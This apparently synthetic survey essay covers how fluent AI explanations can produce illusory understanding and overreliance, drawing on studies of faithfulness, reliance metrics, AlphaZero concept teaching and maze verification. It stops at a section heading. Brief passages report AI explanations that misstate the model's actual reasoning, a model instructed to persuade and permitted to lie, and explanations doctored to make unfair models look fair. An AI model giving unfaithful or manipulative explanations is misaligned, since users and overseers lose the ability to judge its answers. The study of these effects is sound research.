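# Illusory understanding from persuasive but unfaithful AI explanations

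## How an explanation can convince without informing

Illusory understanding is a sense of understanding that exceeds what a person can show when tested. AI systems can produce it by giving reasons for their answers, as most of them now do. Those reasons should help people decide when to accept an answer, but they can also make people more likely to accept any answer, even when it is wrong, and leave them thinking they understand the matter.

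Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults factual questions along with answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In the wrong version, Theta answered yes and gave a fluent supporting paragraph, which the researchers had produced by asking ChatGPT to defend the wrong answer. The paragraph put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Some participants did the division, and one commented that the figures came to nearer 50%. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves like this, and across those three, participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time.

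That figure alone doesn't show that the explanations persuaded people, because the questions were deliberately hard and people also accepted most of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning puzzles, and the researchers then selected for each student a question they had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Some students saw a one-line message in which an AI assistant gave the wrong answer, and 17% switched to it. Others could chat with the assistant for up to five minutes, and 42% switched. The researchers had told the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, and a chat carries flattery and rapport as well as reasons, so the 42% doesn't measure the effect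 of an ordinary explanation. Still, both groups got a wrong answer from an AI, and the chance to chat more than doubled the share of students who adopted it.

### Four things that come apart

Faithful explanations, plausible explanations, correct answers and readers' understanding are easily confused. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful from plausible explanations, a distinction that later work often returns to. A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually produced the model's answer. A plausible explanation convinces readers, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*,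 give the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary impresses a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

A correct answer can come with a plausible explanation that is not faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Alongside ordinary addition, they found a sort of lookup table with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the correct sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves out much of what the model did.

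The same gap can appear in a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The trace gives the hypotenuse as 16 but later uses 13 in the sum, without comment. The final answer of 30 cm is correct, although following the written steps would have given 33.

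Faithful explanations can fail to convince. Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, and the models they tested then often picked that position. A faithful explanation would have been something like "I chose B because B has been right so far". None of the models' explanations mentioned this pattern.

An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT had to work out how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before, and its answer assumed the wrong board size. If that assumption really drove the answer, stating it makes the explanation faithful and also lets a reader find the mistake.

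A faithful explanation does not guarantee that the reader understands, either. A complete log of a model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would learn anything from it. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the milder point that an explanation can accurately reflect a model's decision process and still be too technical to use. People can also understand something without an explanation, as when they can do a sum themselves.

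Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its verdict on a text by highlighting parts of it. The system highlights random content words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept the right verdicts more often and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its verdict. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful, and good decisions by users don't establish that an explanation is faithful.

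Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls one crude test, which is to randomise the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it was not based on what that model had learned.

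Barez and colleagues also require that the stated steps matter, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The answer must not depend on anything unmentioned, and the account must include every factor that made an important difference, though it need not list every computation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but concede that a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning will be unsound. Hardly any explanation will fully meet all these requirements. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

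### Reliance, counted over 200 answers

Whether an explanation helps its reader is a separate question, which researchers can answer by counting how often people accept or reject an AI system's answers when those answers are right and when they are wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual terms for these outcomes. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, underreliance is rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

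The discussion below relies mostly on two further measures. Error detection is the share of wrong answers that people reject. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

Suppose people see 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With no explanation they accept 60 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. Now add an explanation that is merely persuasive, and then, in its place, one that is informative:

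| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error detection | Discrimination | Accuracy of people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| Persuasive explanation | 75 | 65 | 35% | 10 points | 55% |
| Informative explanation | 75 | 35 | 65% | 40 points | 70% |

The persuasive explanation makes people accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. They gain 15 correct judgements and lose 15, so their accuracy doesn't change. The informative explanation produces the same gain on right answers, so a study that measured only right answers would not distinguish the two explanations.

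Accuracy separates the persuasive explanation from the informative one here because half the AI's answers are wrong. Suppose instead that the AI is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy without an explanation is then 59%, since people accept 60% of the many right answers and reject half of the few wrong ones. The persuasive explanation raises it to 71% and the informative one to 74%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from accepting more answers, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. Such compliance works only while the AI is reliable. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object to counting it as appropriate reliance.

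Real results tend to fall between the rows of the table. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a language model's answers, half of them wrong, to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Another group also saw a post-hoc explanation, which a model produces after the answer to justify or account for it. That group accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones.

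The researchers call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a bit harsh by the measures above. Error detection fell from 45.8% to 42.0%, but discrimination rose from about 6 points to 16, and accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the drop in error detection amounts to roughly four judgements. The gain in discrimination isn't much more reliable.

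### Why asking people doesn't help

People can't reliably report whether an explanation helped them if nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Of those 200 answers, readers accepted 140 with the persuasive explanation and 110 with the informative one, in both cases for reasons that looked good. Both groups could honestly give high ratings when asked how clear the explanations were or how far they trust the system.

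When Kim and colleagues asked how well a response justified its answer, explained answers without sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 56.5% of the time for the model's own reasoning trace and 83.0% of the time for the post-hoc explanation, the highest of the four kinds tested. A different model had written that explanation from only the question and the answer, so readers are unlikely to have learned from it how the first model reached its answer.

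Raees and Papangelis caution more generally that trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, whereas appropriate reliance means getting individual cases right. A person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

People's ratings of an assistant can also slightly reflect its accuracy when their decisions do not. Jones and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants were not told the right answer after each decision. Students whose assistant had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row rated it as being wrong more often than students whose assistant had been right four times (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the next question, which they felt unsure about, the two groups followed their assistants almost equally often (89% and 90% of the time, respectively).

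### What a checkable answer costs

An output is legible if people can check it, meaning that they accept it when it is right and are not fooled by a similar-looking wrong one. Legibility describes how well readers perform at this, so it differs from both clarity and faithfulness. It also depends on effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

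The legibility tax is the performance lost, or the extra effort spent, to make an AI system's output legible. A developer may have to train a model to write out steps it could have skipped, or settle for a less accurate model whose work people can follow. At least one training experiment, on school mathematics, has measured this tax.

Judging legibility by how clear an output feels can make the legibility tax, the performance given up to make outputs legible, look too low. A strong language model can easily write fluent, orderly prose. A developer who surveys readers, hears that the explanations are clear and sees no drop in the model's performance will therefore estimate the tax at about zero. That estimate is right if the explanations are informative. If they are merely persuasive, error detection has fallen from 50% to 35%, and nobody has made, or even measured, the sacrifice needed to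 raise it to 65%. The survey results are the same in both cases. It is harder to say whether the risk of error grows as systems become more capable, because a more capable system may write better explanations and also more convincing bad ones.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Comprehension tests ask people how well they understand something and then make them show it. These tests can reveal a gap between perceived and actual understanding, but not how that gap affects decisions. To measure that effect, researchers need controlled experiments that add or withhold an explanation and separately count how often people accept right and wrong answers. Tests of the models themselves can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they involve no readers, so they can't show whether it misleads anyone. Pooled analyses show whether an effect holds across many tasks and groups of participants,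 but they can't measure error detection if the original studies reported only accuracy. Studies of professionals test whether expertise protects people, but they usually have few participants. Training experiments change what a developer rewards a model for, such as convincing a judge or being easy to check, then measure the effects on the model's accuracy and on the people checking its work. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on the size of the tax.

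## Tests that compare felt understanding with actual understanding

People overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as zippers and toilets, and when asked to explain how these work, they give less detail than they believed they could. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations that had to show how the steps were causally connected. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again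 on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so the effect isn't just general overconfidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may happen partly because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair a phone with it, not learn about radio waves.

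*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, takes such experiments to suggest that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion. If so, the feeling that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that the reader has understood it, and weaker evidence that it is true. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies this concern to AI. People may believe they know whatever they can easily look up, so the essay predicts, but does not show, that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

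The drop in ratings is also harder to interpret than it looks. In the standard procedure people re-rate only the items they explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with 831 online participants, who rated six items, tried to explain one, and then re-rated all six. The second and third experiments added a control group, whose members copied out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Average ratings fell by these amounts on the seven-point scale:

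| | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Control group (copied text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| Experiment 2 (devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (devices, nature, politics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Meyers and colleagues found that people who had struggled to explain a zipper became less sure that they understood snow. They found no clear sign that explaining an item lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it more than explaining something else did. The usual account, that people lose confidence because they find particular gaps in their knowledge, doesn't easily explain this. The control group's ratings also fell, by about half as much in the second experiment, so part of the drop comes from being asked twice. A general loss of confidence may still be justified, since people who can't explain a zipper probably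 can't explain a sewing machine either. But a falling rating doesn't establish that someone knew less than they thought unless researchers also test what that person knows.

### Loan predictions in a shaded spreadsheet

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, combined repeated ratings with such a test. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform, where a model predicted each applicant's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven facts about the applicant, such as credit history and number of dependents.

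Participants saw a spreadsheet with 16 applicants. A cell was red if that fact raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects, and hovering over the cell gave the exact figure. These figures were Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. The starting point was 32%, the share of defaults in the data, so for each applicant:

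predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the contributions of the individual facts

For example, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction for one applicant by 7 percentage points. Each row covers a single prediction. The same fact can have a different effect in another row because the facts interact, so people have to work out the model's general behavior from many rows.

In the larger study, 107 crowd workers first looked at predictions without any shading, then explored the shaded version for up to ten minutes. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions and took an eight-question test. Six questions asked them to place the model's prediction for an applicant in one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and two asked them to pick the applicant with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. Finally they saw how many they had got right. Another 40 people, recruited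 through a university mailing list, went through the same stages except the first, with a moderator on a video call. Everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

| Average rating after | Crowd workers | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the shaded explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
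| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood more. They then answered an average of 2.66 of the 8 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing, and their ratings of their own understanding fell by one point when they learned how they had done. Repeated asking can't explain the drop, because the same people had already re-rated themselves twice with hardly any change.

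The moderated group scored about the same (2.85) but lost confidence earlier, while writing. They also spent longer writing, an average of 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7. Chromik and colleagues think that writing an explanation corrects people's sense of understanding only if they put in the effort. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in how the researchers recruited them and in whether anyone was watching.

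The test was demanding. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the different facts. Someone could fully understand that and still put a prediction in the wrong 20-point band. Both groups did better than guessing, so they had learned something about the model. Some of the lost confidence may just be disappointment at a low score. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even when they had got five out of eight right.

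No one took the test before seeing the shading, either. The explanations raised felt understanding by 0.42 points, but the experiment can't show whether actual understanding rose by more or less. People who had studied the explanations did still expect to predict the model better than they could.

Six participants in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how this happens. They looked for rules that would cover all the rows, and when a row didn't fit, they made up a small story to remember it by. One story, "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", left out the effect of other facts such as gender. All six noticed that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

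Technical training doesn't reliably prevent illusory understanding. Chromik and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value. The participants failed to use the charts effectively to uncover problems in the data or the model, though the charts were meant to help them do so.

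### False inferences from true explanations

Empty or dishonest explanations can mislead readers. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether people would misplace their trust in "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but carry no useful information. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani doctored explanations so that unfair models looked fair. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of true explanations in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

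They used two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and decision trees, whose workings anyone can inspect, so that they could be sure every explanation was faithful. The models predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each of the 200 British participants saw four types of explanation:

- the model itself, as an equation or a tree
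- a map of how one person's result would change if two of the measurements changed
- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would turn one person's result into the desirable one

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one of these second statements was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars show how important each measurement is, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. For logistic regression, the researchers had computed the bars from the absolute values of the model's coefficients, which removes the plus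 and minus signs.

On statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On statements it didn't settle, their best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while guessing among three options would give 33%. More than six in ten therefore drew a conclusion from the bar chart that it couldn't support. Some of them may have relied on general knowledge, since many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes. But the question told them to judge from the explanation, so they still credited the chart with information it didn't contain.

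People who made this mistake were also more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more readily people over-interpret it, but their data only partly support this. People found the counterfactual harder to understand and over-interpreted it less, which fits the conclusion. However, the model itself was at least as hard as the counterfactual, and people over-interpreted it about as often as the bar chart and the map, with no significant difference. Participants who understood more of the stated information also did not do significantly better or worse on the unstated information. The safer conclusion is that understanding an explanation doesn't protect people from reading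 more into it than it contains.

Three of the same researchers have since tried to fix the problem. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When a chart didn't contain what participants wanted to know, they often made an assumption about how the chart worked and derived an answer from that assumption. For example, some participants looked at a curve showing how one applicant's score would change as a single fact changed, and took features of the curve as evidence of how important that fact was. Giving participants a dashboard with more charts, or a chatbot that fetched the right chart for each question, did not reliably correct the mistake.

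The researchers then changed the chatbot so that it first explains why the current chart can't answer the user's question, and only then supplies one that can. A language model interprets the question and chooses the method, but ordinary software computes the explanation, which lowers the risk of invented figures. In an experiment with 316 people, the new version significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported inferences, both for bar charts of importance and for the kind of curves described above.

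So people can learn what an explanation doesn't show, at least if something warns them when they are about to infer too much from it. Xuan and colleagues could build a system that gives these warnings because the mathematics of each chart determines which conclusions it can support. A language model's prose explanation of its own answer has no such defined limits.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

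All these experiments test whether people understand a model, but people may also want to learn from a model about its subject. The best evidence that they can learn from a superhuman system comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that human players don't seem to use and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

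They first had to find the ideas. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with an inferior one, recording the activity inside its neural network at each step *t*, which gave them two lists of numbers, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

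The vector thus represents something more present in the preferred line than in the other, which the researchers call a concept. They also reversed the inequality to search for concepts that the preferred line avoids.

Most vectors found this way are useless to a student, since they may represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked how often that version chose the stronger version's move in new positions of the same kind. They also tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

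The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four new ones afterwards. In between, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the first set. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

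| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king and allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

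This is much better evidence of understanding than a rating, because the players had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen, and the researchers had randomly assigned the puzzles to the two sets. The players' scores may understate what they learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 version of the paper by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that in the final test players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another.

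A player could also find the correct move without fully understanding the idea behind it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but after seeing the full line said that one of its later queen moves "didn't occur to me". In the final test, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on the same concept, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player probably hadn't learned it.

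The experiment had only four players, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, and no control group. They also concede that the lessons may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to that because they already search for non-obvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to show whether this happened. The researchers did make this comparison with their machine student, which learned a concept faster from positions that exemplified it than from random ones. But lessons on a concept also improved its play in random positions, and the experiment with humans can't separate such general improvement from learning the concept.

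The average gain is also less certain than reported. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. For changes like these, the usual calculation across 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin.

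The players learned from worked examples. The researchers avoided written explanations because the methods for generating them can fail, so the result is not evidence that fluent prose can teach these concepts. The study also required some of the strongest players alive, a good deal of their time, and concepts selected in advance because they could be taught to a machine. How much of AlphaZero's remaining skill people could learn is unknown.

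The experiment didn't test error detection either. The players learned to match the moves of a much stronger teacher, and nobody showed them a plausible but mistaken line to see whether they would reject it.

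## Experiments that add explanations to the predictions of conventional models

Most experiments on explanations and reliance use conventional models, which predict a number or pick a label, such as an apartment's price or whether a review is positive. In the standard design, one group decides alone, a second sees the AI's prediction, and a third sees the prediction and an explanation. Comparing the third group with the first measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation, and a good prediction helps people even without an explanation. Only comparing the third group with the second isolates the explanation's effect.

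That comparison can still mislead if the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, because they can then become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people assisted by the AI 74.6%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked items on which the AI did about as well as people working alone. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence as well as its prediction, so the experiment tested whether explanations helped more than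 showing confidence alone.

For the reviews, one kind of explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. Another also highlighted words that favoured the opposite verdict, and a third added those words only when the AI was unsure. In some versions a researcher chose the highlighted passages. No software could write usable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book and made up an argument for each wrong option.

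On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the predicted verdict. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing only the prediction and confidence on any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (A review has only two possible verdicts, so accuracy on the AI's mistakes is the same as error detection.) But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. The abstract's claim that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's recommendations "regardless of its correctness" is therefore too broad. Bansal and colleagues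 suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they may have come to distrust the AI. The improvement could also be due to chance, since the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set.

Showing evidence for both verdicts made people more doubtful when the AI's confidence was low, but this didn't significantly improve their accuracy either. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so people who became more doubtful in general could easily lose more correct answers than they gained.

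Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers coded a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI, and 138 of the comments mentioned the explanations. In 29 of these, participants said they had used the explanations to skim the text, and in 17 they said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

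Highlights only approximate what a complex model does, so they can be unfaithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by using a model simple enough to show in full. It was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with its help. Some participants saw the model's fixed numbers, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw the same apartments and predictions, but not how the model calculated them. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two facts or eight.

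People who were shown how the two-fact model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had learned something about it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because it was better at pricing those apartments than they were.

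To see whether people could catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw any version of the model guessed higher prices than people who had no model. Those who could see how the model worked stayed closest to its inflated prediction, even though their screen showed the cause of the mistake.

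The second experiment gave the same result with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. The effect did not appear in the third, where participants had priced every apartment themselves before they knew there would be a model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra information overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. The effect of the red message supports this. But the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and a couple of extra numbers are unlikely to overwhelm people, so "distracted" may be a better word. The finding is also based on very few apartments. The explanation was completely faithful, and people understood it well enough to predict the model's output, but neither helped them catch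 the model's mistake.

### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people skip checks that take too much effort. They think this explains such disappointing results, because in earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. They tested their theory in five studies with 731 people.

Participants had to find the one true exit of a maze out of four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route to that exit. The route was valid whenever the AI was right and went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake. The first three studies varied the size of the maze and the way the route appeared:

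| Maze | Explanation | Wrong answers accepted, compared with a prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | Highlighted route | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted route | No clear difference |
| Large (50 × 50) | Highlighted route | Fewer |
| Large | Route in words ("left, up, right…") | No clear difference |
| Large | Highlighted route that stops at the wall | Fewer |
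| Large | Highlighted route that turns blue after the wall | None accepted |

This is roughly what the theory predicts, although the researchers had expected highlights to help in medium mazes too. People can solve a small maze quickly, so a highlighted route saves them little work, but it saves them a lot in a large maze. Written directions describe the same route, but tracing them through the grid is tedious. In an exploratory analysis, highlights also improved people's accuracy in the large mazes. The highlights must therefore have done more than make people suspicious, because rejecting answers indiscriminately would lower accuracy when the AI is usually right. The result in the last row is the least certain, since only 15 people saw that version.

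In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance. But the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route and every right answer with a valid one. A real model may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.

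*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a solution to the mathematical puzzle of colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A solution may take extremely long to find, but it is easy to check because one only has to look at each link once.

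Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let the reader verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the answer.

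Fok and Weld support their claim with a list of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 other tasks, they did not. In the remaining three, including two used by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanations.

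The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they classified the explanations. At least one of the five successes is also doubtful. Fok and Weld count a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a study in which people and AI together did not beat the AI alone. Beating the AI alone is a demanding standard, because if the AI is far better than people at a task, an explanation could greatly improve their detection of its errors and still fail to meet it.

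Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure should accept the AI's answer, yet this counts as overreliance whenever the AI happens to be wrong. They would rather ask whether people follow whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. This is a fairer way to judge the person's choice, but detecting errors is still just as important when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

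*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the opposite of the maze studies' result. In the experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers treated a biography as difficult if people who saw no suggestion disagreed about it. On easy biographies, the highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest.

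The two results are compatible because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes work to solve, but anyone shown the route can see that it is correct. A biography is difficult when it fits several professions, not when it is long, and highlighting a few words doesn't show the reader which profession is correct. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general rule, because people given mazes could verify routes that they hadn't found themselves.

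The evidence from the biographies is also fairly weak. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group's answers with those people gave before they had any AI help, they found no significant difference, at any level of difficulty, in how much the wrong suggestions had misled the two groups. They analysed only the AI's mistakes, so the highlights may also have made people reject more correct suggestions.

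### Making people think before they accept

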